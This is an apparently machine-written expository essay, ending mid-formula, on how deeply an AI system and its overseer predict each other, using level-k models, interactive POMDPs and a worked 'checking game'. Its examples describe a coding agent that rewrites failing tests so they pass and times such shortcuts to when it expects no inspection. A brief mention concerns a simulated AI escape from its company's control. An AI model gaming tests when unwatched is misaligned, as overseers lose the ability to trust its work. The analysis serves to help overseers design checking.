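# How many levels of mutual prediction an AI system and its overseer need in multi-step interaction

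## What it means for a system and its overseer to predict each other

In mutual prediction, two agents each choose what to do partly by forecasting the other, and each forecast may include the other's forecast. Poker players and drivers at a junction both do this. Mutual prediction arises between an AI system and its overseer whenever the system works through a task in many steps and the overseer, a person or another program, can inspect and correct the work. The system's best next step may depend on whether an inspection is coming, and the value of an inspection depends on what the system has probably done.

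Suppose a coding agent has to make a program's failing tests pass. It edits a file, runs the tests, reads the output and edits again, perhaps thirty times. The overseer occasionally reads one of the finished edits, but sees little of what the agent tried along the way. The agent sees which edits the overseer complained about. When there is no complaint, it can't tell whether the overseer read the edit and liked it or never looked.

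Research on multi-agent planning commonly assumes such a partial view. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) introduced the interactive POMDP, a model of planning under uncertainty in which the hidden state includes the other agent's beliefs and way of deciding. An agent in this model cannot rely on seeing the other's actions, so it has to infer them from their effects, and it never sees the other's beliefs directly. An overseer who can read an AI system's written reasoning is somewhat better placed, but this advantage is limited. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) cites studies in which language models acted on features of the input that their explanations never mentioned.

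Here, a prediction is a probability for each thing the other might do. A policy is a rule that takes what an agent has seen so far and returns an action, or a probability for each action. A program that assigns a 10% probability to "the overseer opens this edit" and acts on that number is predicting the overseer, whatever else happens inside it.

### Building up the levels

The starting point is a system that ignores the overseer. It edits the way its training disposed it to, and would make the same edits if nobody ever looked at them.

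A system might instead predict the overseer. It expects the overseer to open one edit in ten, because that is the overseer's routine, and picks the edit that serves it best at that rate of inspection. It assumes that the overseer follows this routine without predicting what the system will do.

A more careful overseer may suspect that the system is counting on the routine, and so check most closely the edits where such a system would cut corners. This overseer predicts what the system expects the overseer to do. A system could in turn predict that the overseer will do this, and the levels could logically continue from there.

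An agent's level is the number of these nested predictions. The oblivious system has level 0, the system that reckons with the routine has level 1, and the suspicious overseer has level 2. Zhang and Sarkar give the standard formal version. A level-0 agent forms no beliefs about anyone, so the analyst has to stipulate its behaviour from outside; that stipulated behaviour is the anchor. Every agent above it plays a best response, the action that gives it the most, given what it expects the other to do. Writing aₖ for the action at level k and BR for "best response to",

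aₖ = BR(aₖ₋₁), for every k from 1 upwards.

In one of the games that Zhang and Sarkar set for language models, two players each name a whole number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount. A player who names exactly two less than the other gets 24 on top, and a player who names exactly one less gets 8. A level-0 player names 70, the natural choice for someone who looks only at the basic payment. A level-1 player expects 70 and names 68, for a total of 92. A level-2 player expects 68 and names 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. If level 0 named 61 instead, level 1 would name 59 and level 2 would name 57. So an analyst who is wrong about level 0 carries the mistake into the levels above, even if the rest of the reasoning is correct.

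The formula describes the level-k model, in which each agent assumes the other is exactly one level below itself. In the cognitive hierarchy model, an agent instead holds a probability distribution over all the levels below its own. For example, an overseer might think it 60% likely that the system is oblivious and 40% likely that it is watching the routine, and respond to that mixture.

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes a method in which agent A simulates B's decision, which requires B's simulation of A, and so on down to a depth fixed in advance. At that depth, the designer assumes a distribution over actions, such as an equal chance for each. In practice the calculation starts there and works upward. The best response to that distribution becomes the prediction used at the next level, and this repeats until A has its own action. Every agent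 in this scheme believes that it reasons more deeply than the other, as Albrecht and Stone point out, but two agents who face each other cannot both be right.

A level therefore describes how an agent reasons, including what it assumes about the other agent, and that assumption can be false. In *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011), a level-2 player A acts as though B had level 1 and as though B took A for level 0, whatever B's real level is. An observer also cannot always infer an agent's level from its action. Zhang and Sarkar show this with a simplified bargaining game in which two agents claim items from a common pool and get nothing if their claims overlap. If the level-0 agent claims some bundle, the level-1 agent's best response is to claim everything else. The level-2 agent's best response is then to claim the original bundle, which is the same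 action the level-0 agent took.

An equilibrium is a pair of policies, each of which is a best response to the other, so neither agent is a step ahead. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes the Nash equilibrium, the standard form, as the limit of level-k reasoning at infinite depth. That is right when the chain of best responses converges, but it may never converge. In another of Zhang and Sarkar's games, with five players in a ring, the chain runs 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 and then returns to 20, so further depth only repeats the cycle. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange*, likewise warn that an infinite hierarchy need not end in a Nash equilibrium.

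An overseer has practical reasons, too, not to assume equilibrium from the start. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that a game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and that an equilibrium gives no guidance for dealing with an agent that departs from it. An overseer meeting a new system faces both problems. The usual justification of equilibrium also relies on common knowledge (facts that both sides know, both know that both know, and so on without end), which is a demanding assumption for a first deployment.

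### Where the counting starts

Different fields start counting levels in different places, which makes their results harder to compare. In an interactive POMDP, the count is called the "strategy level". A planner at strategy level 0 treats the other agent's actions as noise in the environment and plans as well as it can given that noise. In the level-k count, this planner is already at level 1, because it best-responds to a fixed pattern of behaviour. The clearest example is *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), a variant for settings where the agents can see everything. Its level-0 agent computes the best response to another agent that it believes acts at random.

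Work with roots in psychology often starts one level lower, at −1. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) count "depth of mentalising". An agent of depth −1 does not model the other agent, one of depth 0 models the other as having depth −1, and one of depth 1 models the other as having depth 0. Hula and colleagues use the same numbers and explain the levels in everyday terms. At −1 the agent acts on an impersonal environment. At 0 it asks what type its partner is, at 1 what type the partner thinks the agent is, and at 2 what type the partner thinks the agent thinks the partner is.

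| What the agent does | Level-k count | Strategy level in an interactive POMDP | Depth of mentalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a habit and predicts nobody | 0 | no number of its own | −1 |
| Responds to an other that predicts nobody | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Responds to an other of level 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Responds to an other of level 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The rows match only roughly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's planner at strategy level 0 treats the other agent as unchanging noise and cannot update that view during the interaction, whereas Alon and colleagues' depth-0 agent infers the other's preferences from its moves. In Hula and colleagues' model, even the agent at level −1 averages over how different types of partner might respond, which is already a crude forecast.

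Logicians and psychologists also speak of *orders* of theory of mind, the ability to reason about the mental states of others. In *Logic in the Lab* (Verbrugge, 2013), zero-order reasoning concerns facts about the world, and reasoning of order k+1 models reasoning of order k. "Bob knows that Alice knows that he wrote a novel under pseudonym" is second-order. These orders count attributed states of mind, so a system that treats the overseer's inspection rate as a fact about its surroundings can manage with zero-order reasoning, although it has level 1 by the level-k count.

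The level-k count is the one in use from here on: level 0 predicts nobody.

### Two other things called depth or levels

A chess program that searches twelve moves ahead is "deep" in a different sense. Its depth is its horizon, the number of future steps an agent takes into account. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's finite-horizon version, an agent with horizon T maximises the expected sum of its next T rewards.

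Hula and colleagues treat planning horizon and level as separate quantities in their model of a ten-round trust game. In each round an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to a trustee, the experimenter triples what was sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. The model describes each player by a level, a degree of guilt about coming out ahead, and a planning horizon of 0, 2 or 7 rounds, so a player can have a high level and a short horizon. Level and horizon can also vary separately in oversight. The coding agent may know only the overseer's routine and still plan all thirty edits around it. An overseer may reason three levels deep about the current edit without considering the next one.

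"Levels of oversight" counts the overseers in a chain, which is different from counting levels of prediction. In one proposal for supervising very capable AI, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and examines how many steps to use. More steps make each gap in ability smaller, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Across a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating of general ability, the paper estimates a 51.7% chance of success when the contest at each step is a debate before a judge, and 9.4% when it is a simulated attempt by an AI to escape its company's control.

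Their levels count pairs of models, not how deeply the two members of a pair predict each other. A tower of five overseers might contain no model above level 1 in mutual prediction, while a single overseer facing one system might reach level 4.

### The checking game

A small game illustrates this with numbers. At each step, the system either complies with its instructions or takes a shortcut, such as rewriting a failing test so that it passes. At the same time, the overseer either checks the step or leaves it unchecked. The payoffs below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

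| | Overseer checks | Overseer does not check |
|---|---|---|
| System complies | system 0, overseer −1 | system 0, overseer 0 |
| System takes the shortcut | system −3, overseer −1 | system +1, overseer −5 |

The overseer loses 1 in time and attention for every check and 5 for every unchecked shortcut. A check that finds a shortcut prevents the harm. The system gains 1 from an unnoticed shortcut and loses 3 from one the overseer catches. These payoffs give the system a reason to cut corners, which a real system may or may not have.

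The overseer's decision depends on p, the probability it assigns to the system taking the shortcut. If the overseer checks, it loses 1 for certain. If it doesn't check, it loses 5 with probability p, so its expected loss is 5p. Checking is better when 5p is greater than 1, so when p is above 20%. If p is 30%, the expected loss from not checking is 1.5 and the overseer should check. At 10% that loss falls to 0.5, which is less than the loss from checking, so the overseer should not check.

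Let q be the probability that the system assigns to being checked. Complying has a payoff of 0. A shortcut has a payoff of +1 if there is no check and −3 if there is one, so its expected payoff is (1−q) − 3q = 1 − 4q. This is positive when q is below 25%. For example, the expected payoff is 0.6 when q is 10% and −0.6 when q is 40%.

Economists call this structure an inspection game, the usual model of police and offenders, in which inspection is costly and violations are strategic. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies it to an AI "solver" and its auditor. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) starts from an odd property of these games, which is that in equilibrium each side acts at random, with probabilities that depend only on the *other* side's payoffs. A heavier penalty for offenders therefore reduces inspections but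 doesn't change the rate of offending. In the laboratory experiments that *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* reviews, higher punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. An overseer who assumes equilibrium play may therefore be wrong about how the agent will behave.

The two thresholds, 20% and 25%, follow from the payoffs alone, but the probabilities to compare with them have to be estimated. The overseer has to get p from a model of the system, and that model may need to include the system's own estimate of q. Over many steps, both estimates change with what each side observes. This raises three questions: how to represent these nested predictions, how many levels a decision needs, and how reliable the resulting probabilities are when the other side may not reason as the model assumes.

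## How nested predictions are written down over many steps

An overseer following a thirty-step task needs to estimate p, the probability that the next step is a shortcut, and revise the estimate as partial evidence arrives. For one agent in an uncertain world, the standard tool is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of the possible states of the world, the agent's actions and observations, the probability that an action turns one state into another, the probability of each observation in each state, and a reward. The agent never sees the state directly, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for every state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. The current belief contains everything in the history that matters for the next decision, so the agent doesn't need to store the history.

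A POMDP can represent a second agent only as noise, such as a fixed assumption that 10% of steps are shortcuts, which the overseer cannot refine using what it sees during the task. The interactive POMDP of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi makes the other agent part of the hidden state.

### The interactive state

An interactive state combines a physical state, such as the contents of the files and a record of which steps the overseer checked, with a model of the other agent. A belief therefore assigns probabilities to combinations of the two, for example a 5% probability that both the code contains a hidden shortcut and the system adapts to the inspection routine.

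Some models of the other agent are simple rules that turn its past observations into actions. Under such a rule, the agent might pick every action with equal chance or follow a fixed pattern. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call these models subintentional. The model in which the system takes shortcuts out of habit, whatever the overseer does, is one example.

An intentional model ascribes beliefs and goals to the other agent. It consists of the agent's *type*, which combines its current belief with its *frame*. The frame specifies the actions open to the agent, what it can observe, how it believes the world works, its rewards, and how it adds them up over time. Anyone who knows an agent's type and assumes that it acts optimally given its belief can compute what it will do. A type omits details such as processor speed and available memory. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that including them would make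 predictions more accurate but harder to compute. The omission could matter for a language model whose behaviour depends on how long it may reason before it acts.

The framework assumes that neither agent can see the other's model or change it directly, so an agent can shift the other's beliefs only by doing something the other can observe. Ruling out direct changes is natural for two robots, but a developer who retrains an AI system between tasks does change its model directly. The assumption is easier to defend within a single task. The framework can treat written reasoning that the overseer can read as part of the physical state.

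### Updating the belief after a step

Suppose the planner has taken action u and received observation o. In slightly condensed form, its new belief in the physical state s′ and the model m′ is

b′(s′, m′) = c · Σ b(s, m) · Pr(a | m) · T(s′ | s, u, a) · O(o | s′, u, a) · Pr(m′ | m, u, a, s′).

The sum runs over every earlier pair (s, m) and every action a that the other agent might have taken, and c scales the results so that they add up to 1. The factors correspond to a sequence of steps:

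1. Start from the old belief b(s, m).
2. Solve the other agent's model to find how likely it was to take action a.
3. Work out how both actions together changed the physical state, using the transition function T.
4. Weigh each possibility by how well it explains the planner's own observation, using the observation function O.
5. Work out what the other agent probably observed, and how that changed its belief.

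An ordinary POMDP has no counterpart to the second and fifth steps. The fifth step also creates the nesting. If the other agent models the planner, the planner's update must include a simpler copy of itself to update that agent's belief, and so on down to an agent that models nobody.

### One update in the checking game

These probabilities, like the payoffs, are invented. The overseer considers two models of the system, which makes it a level-2 overseer. It gives 80% probability to a level-0 system that takes a shortcut at 10% of steps out of habit, and 20% to a level-1 system that expects the overseer to repeat its last choice. After an unchecked step, the level-1 system expects no check and a gain of 1 from a shortcut, so it takes one with probability 90%. After a checked step, it expects a check and a loss of 3 from a shortcut, so it takes one with probability 10%. In both cases, it has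 a 10% chance of slipping and making the choice it expects to be worse. The system learns after each step whether the overseer checked it, but the overseer sees what the system did only if it checked.

Step 1 went unchecked, so the risk at step 2 is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

The probability of a shortcut is 0.26, which is above the 0.20 at which checking becomes worthwhile, so the overseer checks. If it finds a shortcut, the probability it assigns to the system being level-1 rises from 20% to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%, because the level-1 system accounts for 0.18 of the 0.26. If it finds compliance, that probability falls to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 3%.

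| | Step 2 was a shortcut | Step 2 was compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the system has level 1 | 69% | 3% |
| Risk at step 3 | 10% | 10% |
| Risk at step 4 if step 3 goes unchecked | 65% | 12% |
| Risk at step 4 if the overseer checks step 3 | 10% | 10% |

The risk at step 3 is 10% even after the overseer has caught a shortcut. Because the overseer has just checked, a level-1 system expects another check and mostly complies, while the risk from a level-0 system stays at 10%. The overseer can reasonably skip the check at step 3, but the risk then rises to 65%.

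A check changes what the overseer should predict in two ways. It gives evidence about which system the overseer is dealing with, and it changes what a level-1 system will do next. An overseer who overlooked the second effect might mistake the drop in shortcuts at step 3 for a lasting change in the system. A check at step 3 would not help tell the two systems apart, because both take shortcuts at the same rate there.

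The example is simple partly because the system always knows whether the overseer checked. Suppose instead that the overseer corrects shortcuts quietly and settles the penalty at the end of the task, so the system notices a check only 70% of the time. After the check at step 2, a level-1 system then takes a shortcut at step 3 with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 34%. If the overseer is 69% confident that the system is level-1, the overall risk at step 3 is about 27% instead of 10%, and the overseer should check again. The overseer has the same evidence about the system in both versions but a different estimate of what the system saw.

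Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's own example extends this to an agent that tracks another's changing belief. Two players face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The payoff is 10 for opening the prize door, -100 for opening the tiger's door, and -1 for listening. A listener hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Player i starts with no idea where the tiger is, and knows that player j has none either. By solving j's decision problem, i predicts that j will listen first. Now i listens too, and hears a growl on the left, which raises its belief that the tiger is there to 85%. Player i doesn't know what j heard, but j's belief that the tiger is on the left must now be either 85% or 15%. Since the tiger is probably on the left, j probably heard the same thing, and i calculates a 74.5% chance that j's belief is 85%.

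### From beliefs to actions

A belief only matters through the action it leads to. The value of a belief in an interactive POMDP is

An agent with belief b chooses the action u that maximizes its expected reward now plus the discounted expected value of its next belief, so the value of b is U(b) = max over u of [ expected reward now + γ · Σ Pr(o | u, b) · U(b after u and o) ]. Here o is the observation that follows the action, the sum is over all possible observations, and γ is the discount factor.

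The sum runs over the observations the planner might receive, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. The expected reward depends on the other agent's action, so the planner averages over the actions each model predicts.

In the checking game at step 2, the overseer loses 1 if it checks and 5 × 0.26, or 1.3 on average, if it doesn't, so checking is better by 0.3 when only the current step counts. Over two steps, without discounting, the comparison also includes step 3. If the overseer checks at step 2, the risk of a shortcut at step 3 is 10%, and not checking there adds an average loss of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. If it doesn't check at step 2, it learns nothing and the risk at step 3 is again 26%. It then does better to check at step 3, for a total of 2.3. The advantage of checking at step 2 grows to 0.8 because the check also deters the next shortcut.

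Value iteration computes these values for longer and longer horizons, starting from the last step. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that, with a finite level of nesting, it converges to a single answer and each pass multiplies the remaining error by γ or less. If γ is 0.9, no reward exceeds 5 and an error of 0.1 is acceptable, their formula gives 59 passes, though a single pass can take an extremely large amount of computation.

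They also show how the extra modelling helps in the tiger game. A planner that treats the other player as noise assumes at every step that this player opens each door with probability 10% and listens with probability 80%. A planner that uses an interactive POMDP, after one growl on the left and with two steps to go, puts the chance that the other player listens at 96.6%. It can then trust the growls it hears more, because the tiger would have moved if the other player had opened a door. The gain disappears when only one step remains.

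### Building upwards, and where to stop

*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014), a later paper by the same two researchers, gives the cleanest version of the construction, which starts from the lowest level of prediction. S denotes the set of physical states.

- At strategy level 0, a belief is a probability distribution over S. Any other agent counts as noise, so this is an ordinary POMDP.
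- At strategy level 1, a belief is a distribution over pairs of a physical state and a level-0 type of the other agent.
- At strategy level l, a belief is a distribution over pairs of a physical state and a type of the other agent at level l − 1.

Subintentional models can appear at any level, and in the original framework an agent may consider all the levels below its own. The overseer in the worked example has strategy level 1, which corresponds to level 2 in the level-k count.

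By definition, beliefs about beliefs can be nested forever. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the nesting because an agent with infinitely nested beliefs corresponds to a function that no computer can calculate. A program could only approach the correct update by computing more and more levels. Their second reason is self-reference. An agent that was optimal without any limit would need to model the other agent's model of itself, and they compare the resulting impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem. However, an agent that stops at a finite level may fail to predict one that reasons more deeply.

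Even a short hierarchy is awkward to store. In the tiger game, a level-0 belief is one number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. A level-1 belief needs a curve for each physical state, showing how likely each value of the other player's number is. A level-2 belief is a distribution over such curves, and each curve may need any number of coefficients to describe. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz prove that from level 2 upwards, a computable belief must assign no probability to some of the other agent's possible beliefs. A planner at that depth therefore has to choose in advance which beliefs to consider. The framework gives no rule for choosing them and leaves the choice of a prior over models as an open problem.

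### The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

Economists developed a simpler notation for one-shot games, where both players move once and at the same time. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) sets out the versions in common use. In its level-k model, a level-0 player picks each available action with equal probability. A level-k player makes an error with probability εₖ and otherwise plays a best response to level k − 1, choosing with equal probability among actions that are equally good.

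The level-1 system in the checking game follows this pattern with an error rate of 10%. Its anchor is an overseer who repeats the last choice, whereas the standard model's is one who acts at random. The overseer in the example also allows for errors, while Wright and Leyton-Brown's level-k players ignore the errors of the players below them.

Whether errors should have a constant rate is debatable. In *quantal response*, mistakes become rarer as they lose more payoff. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff), where a larger λ means fewer mistakes. Suppose λ is set so that the level-1 system takes a shortcut 90% of the time when it expects to gain 1. When it expects to lose 3, the same λ gives a shortcut rate of 1 in 730, far below the 10% in the example. Wright and Leyton-Brown first compared five families of models on ten data sets of human play in two-player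 games, and found that a model combining levels with quantal response predicted unseen choices best. An overseer who estimates the error rate from mistakes that lose the system little may therefore overestimate how often it makes mistakes that lose it more.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed what a player believes about the others. If f(h) is the true share of players at level h, a level-k player believes that the share is

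gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)] for h below k, and 0 otherwise.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player at level k correctly estimates the relative proportions of players at lower levels, but wrongly believes that nobody reasons as deeply as it does. Its beliefs become more accurate as k grows. In the level-k model they become less accurate, because each player thinks everyone else is exactly one level below it, so a level-5 player thinks everyone else is at level 4. Camerer and colleagues considered letting players recognise others at their own level, but this made the model harder to solve and fitted their data worse.

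For f they chose the Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) · τᵏ / k!,

whose single parameter τ is the average level. Their argument for it starts from working memory. If each further step of reasoning is harder than the one before, the ratio of players at level k to players at level k − 1 should fall as k rises. Making that ratio proportional to 1/k yields the Poisson distribution. In four of five data sets, replacing it with seven freely chosen frequencies improved the fit, measured by log likelihood, by less than 1%. *CHBench* (2025) applies the same definition to language models, with a separate average for each player.

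The overseer's 80/20 prior can be written in this form with τ = 0.25, because a level-2 player weighs level 1 against level 0 in the ratio τ to 1. Camerer and colleagues suggest τ = 1.5 for people, which would put 60% on the level-1 system and raise the risk at step 2 to 58%. Wright and Leyton-Brown dispute that figure and put τ between 0.51 and 0.59, which gives a risk of about 38%. The overseer should check whenever it puts more than 12.5% on the level-1 system, as it does in all three cases. Estimates from people may not apply to an AI system, but a decision like this one can stay the same even if the estimate of τ is far off.

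### Letting the hierarchy learn

As first defined, both models leave out time. They have no physical state that actions can change, and no way for a player to learn the other's level from what it does. *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form* (Lin and Palfrey, 2024) extended the cognitive hierarchy to games with several moves. A player starts with the proportions gₖ(h), multiplies each by the probability that a player at level h would have made the moves seen so far, and rescales the results to sum to 1. These are the player's new beliefs. The overseer's jump from 20% to 69% is a calculation of this kind.

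Lin (2022), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, added private information to this scheme. The test case is a puzzle in which two players can each see whether the other's face is dirty, but not their own. If at least one face is dirty, both players hear an announcement saying so. In each round a player may claim to have a dirty face or wait, and a wrong claim costs money. A player who sees a dirty face and hears no claim in the first round should conclude that both faces are dirty, since otherwise the other player would have seen a clean face and claimed at once. But this only follows if the other player reasons, because one that waits at random could also have stayed silent. Silence is therefore evidence about both the player's own face and the other's level, so the player's beliefs about them become linked. When Lin refitted the models to data from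 an earlier laboratory experiment, the version with updating explained the choices significantly better than the one-shot version.

Overseers face a similar ambiguity when a system complies after a check, because the system may have no interest in shortcuts or may expect another check. Lin's framework can represent both possibilities, but it assumes that all players see all moves at the end of each round, whereas an overseer sees only the steps it checks.

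*Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) uses a blunter rule for learning about levels, in which a player assumes the opponent has the highest level below its own that fits the moves so far. If the checking game had no slips, a level-1 system would always take a shortcut after an unchecked step. An overseer using this rule would start out certain that the system was level 1, then become certain that it was level 0 after seeing a single compliant step follow an unchecked one. The rule needs no prior, but it doesn't distinguish a likely explanation from one that is barely possible.

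Over many steps, a random level 0 must be specified carefully, because it could choose evenly at each step or evenly among whole plans. In *Reduced Strategies and Cognitive Hierarchies in the Extensive and Normal Form*, Battigalli (2023) traced a disagreement between two ways of writing down the same sequential game entirely to how level 0 randomises. In a thirty-step task that ends at the first shortcut, a level-0 system that chooses evenly at each step has a 50% probability of taking a shortcut at step 1. The same task has 31 distinguishable plans, which are to take the shortcut at one of the thirty steps or never to take it. If the system chooses evenly among these plans, the probability at step 1 is about 3%. Every higher level responds differently to these two versions of level 0.

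### Nested MDPs, for when everyone can see

If both agents can observe the physical state, most of the difficulty goes away. The POMDP becomes a plain Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the agent always knows the state. Hoang and Low (2013), in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions for Interacting with Self-Interested Agents*, stack these into a nested MDP. Their level 0 is level 1 in the level-k count. At their level k, the planner predicts the other agent's action in state s as

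π̂(action | s) = Σ p(i) · πᵢ(action | s), for i from 0 to k − 1,

where πᵢ is the best policy of an agent at level i and p(i) is the probability that the other agent has that level. With no information about p, Hoang and Low make all the levels equally likely. The planner then finds its own best policy by working backwards from the last step.

A nested MDP is a cognitive hierarchy with a physical state and future steps. Solving it takes little computation because the best policy for each lower level is calculated once per state and then reused. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of levels and the length of the horizon. But p(i) stays fixed during the task. An overseer who kept its 80/20 mixture would predict a 26% risk after every unchecked step, and would still predict 26% at step 4 after catching a shortcut at step 2, where the full update gives 65%. A nested MDP also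 assumes that the overseer can see whether a step was a shortcut, but the overseer normally has to check to find out.

Hoang and Low's I-POMDP Lite is a compromise in which the planner has only partial information but predicts the other agent as if that agent could see everything. They prove that, for the lowest level, the resulting error in the other agent's estimated payoffs is small when its observations are accurate and its actions have predictable results. An overseer using this method would treat the system as though it always knew about past checks. In the version of the checking game with quiet corrections, that assumption gave a risk of 10% at step 3, when the correct figure was 27%.

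### What the full calculation costs

The computation needed to solve the full interactive POMDP grows quickly with the number of strategy levels. Suppose the planner considers at most M models of the other agent at each level. To solve a problem at level l, it must first solve M problems at level l − 1, each of which requires solving M problems at level l − 2, and so on down. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give the total as on the order of M^l POMDPs. With ten models per level, one level of nesting requires solving about ten POMDPs, and three levels require about a thousand.

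Each of those POMDPs is hard to solve on its own. For a finite horizon, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi classify the nested problem as PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. No known method solves all such problems quickly. *Optimal Control of Infinite Horizon Partially Observable Decision Processes* (2009) reports that finding the best history-dependent policy is already PSPACE-complete for a single agent. The number of possible histories suggests why. At each step of the checking game, the overseer either doesn't look, finds a shortcut or finds compliance, so thirty steps allow 3³⁰ histories, about 200 trillion. The checking game is still easy because the overseer's belief and last choice summarize each history, but a realistic task may have no such short summary.

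With an infinite horizon, the problem also inherits undecidability from POMDPs, so no algorithm can find an exactly optimal policy in every case. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) extends this claim to near-optimal policies with discounted rewards. That is hard to reconcile with the convergence of value iteration, because a program can use the error bound to determine when to stop. The finite case matters more for an overseer because tasks end.

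These results describe the worst case, and the theory still has gaps. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) gives tight bounds for a planner that doesn't know which of several possible environments it faces, where the environment is fixed from the start. This resembles an overseer facing one of several systems that each follow a fixed policy. When an opponent also chooses an action in every round, the exact complexity was still open in May 2026, as far as the researchers knew.

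### Sampling and learned approximations

Practical planners approximate beliefs rather than computing them exactly. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz use a particle filter, which represents a belief as a collection of concrete guesses. For example, the overseer could start with 100 guesses about the system, 80 that it is level 0 and 20 that it is level 1. Suppose a level-0 system would take a shortcut with probability 0.1 and a level-1 system with probability 0.9. When a check at step 2 finds a shortcut, the filter weights each guess by the matching probability. It then draws 100 new guesses in proportion to these weights, of which about 69 will be level 1. In their interactive version, each guess about the other agent also contains a collection of guesses representing that agent's belief. The filter can represent beliefs that have no compact formula, but the total number of guesses still grows exponentially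 with the level.

Because sampling beliefs doesn't reduce the number of possible futures, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also sample which observations to plan for, so that the planner looks ahead along only some of the likely paths. They derive error bounds for one level of nesting and explain why such bounds are hard to derive for deeper nesting. Hoang and Low doubt that such methods scale. They argue that larger problems require such coarse sampling that the resulting policy is poor, and that it may be better to solve a simplified problem well than to solve the full one badly.

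Learning can also reduce the computation needed before each action. *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning* (2019) applies the Poisson mixture over lower levels to multi-agent learning, so that an agent trains its policy against a mix of opponents that reason at lower levels. Most of the computation then happens during training. However, the mixture describes opponents as the designer imagined them, so an overseer may need more training before it can usefully predict a system that behaves unlike any of them.

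## How many levels a single decision needs

Each additional level multiplies the computation, so an overseer needs to know how many levels are enough. In the simplest case, where both sides move once and at the same time, the answer depends on the sequence of best responses, each one a response to the one before. In some games the sequence settles on one action, and further levels don't change the decision. In others it cycles, so one more level can reverse the decision.

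### Deleting dominated actions

An action is strictly dominated if some alternative gives the agent a higher payoff no matter what the other side does. A rational agent never takes such an action, and an agent who knows that the other side is rational never expects it to take one.

Suppose the overseer in the checking game learns so much from reading a step that its payoff from checking is +0.5 instead of −1. Checking is then better than not checking whether the system complies (0.5 against 0) or takes a shortcut (0.5 against −5), so the first round of deletion removes not checking. The overseer is now sure to catch a shortcut, so the system gets −3 for taking one and 0 for complying. The second round therefore removes the shortcut, which leaves only checking and complying.

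Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out what rationality alone implies in a game. They call an action rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the other player will do. Every action that this belief treats as possible must also be a best response to some belief about the first player, and so on without end. To find these actions, Bernheim starts with all of them and deletes, for both players at once, any that are not a best response to some belief about the other player's remaining actions. He repeats this until there are none left to delete. With two players, this is equivalent to deleting strictly dominated actions round by round.

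Each round of deletion corresponds to one level. A level-0 agent may do anything, so its action need not survive any round. A level-1 action is a best response to something, so it survives the first round. A level-2 action is a best response to an action that survived the first round, so it survives the second, and a level-k action survives k rounds. If a single action is left after R rounds, every agent of level R or higher takes it, whatever the anchor was. In the altered checking game, R is 2. A level-1 system might still take the shortcut, because its anchor may be an overseer who never looks. A level-2 system expects the overseer to act in the overseer's own interest, so it complies.

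Fewer levels can be enough if the anchor happens to be favorable. If level 0 were an overseer who always checks, a level-1 system would comply too. R is the number of levels needed when the analyst doesn't trust the anchor.

Asheim and Dufwenberg point out that a rationalizable action may still be weakly dominated, meaning that it is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. For example, Bernheim credits Mark Machina with a game in which two players each name a positive whole number and the lower number wins. Naming 1 can never lose, yet every number is rationalizable. A player can defend 7 by expecting 8, the other can defend 8 by expecting 9, and so on without end. An overseer who wants this kind of reasoning to rule out a shortcut therefore has to make the shortcut strictly worse than complying, not merely no better.

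### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the best-known game of this kind, everyone in a large group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 60 should name 40. Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026), in *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning*, give the guess at level k as

sₖ = γᵏ · s₀,

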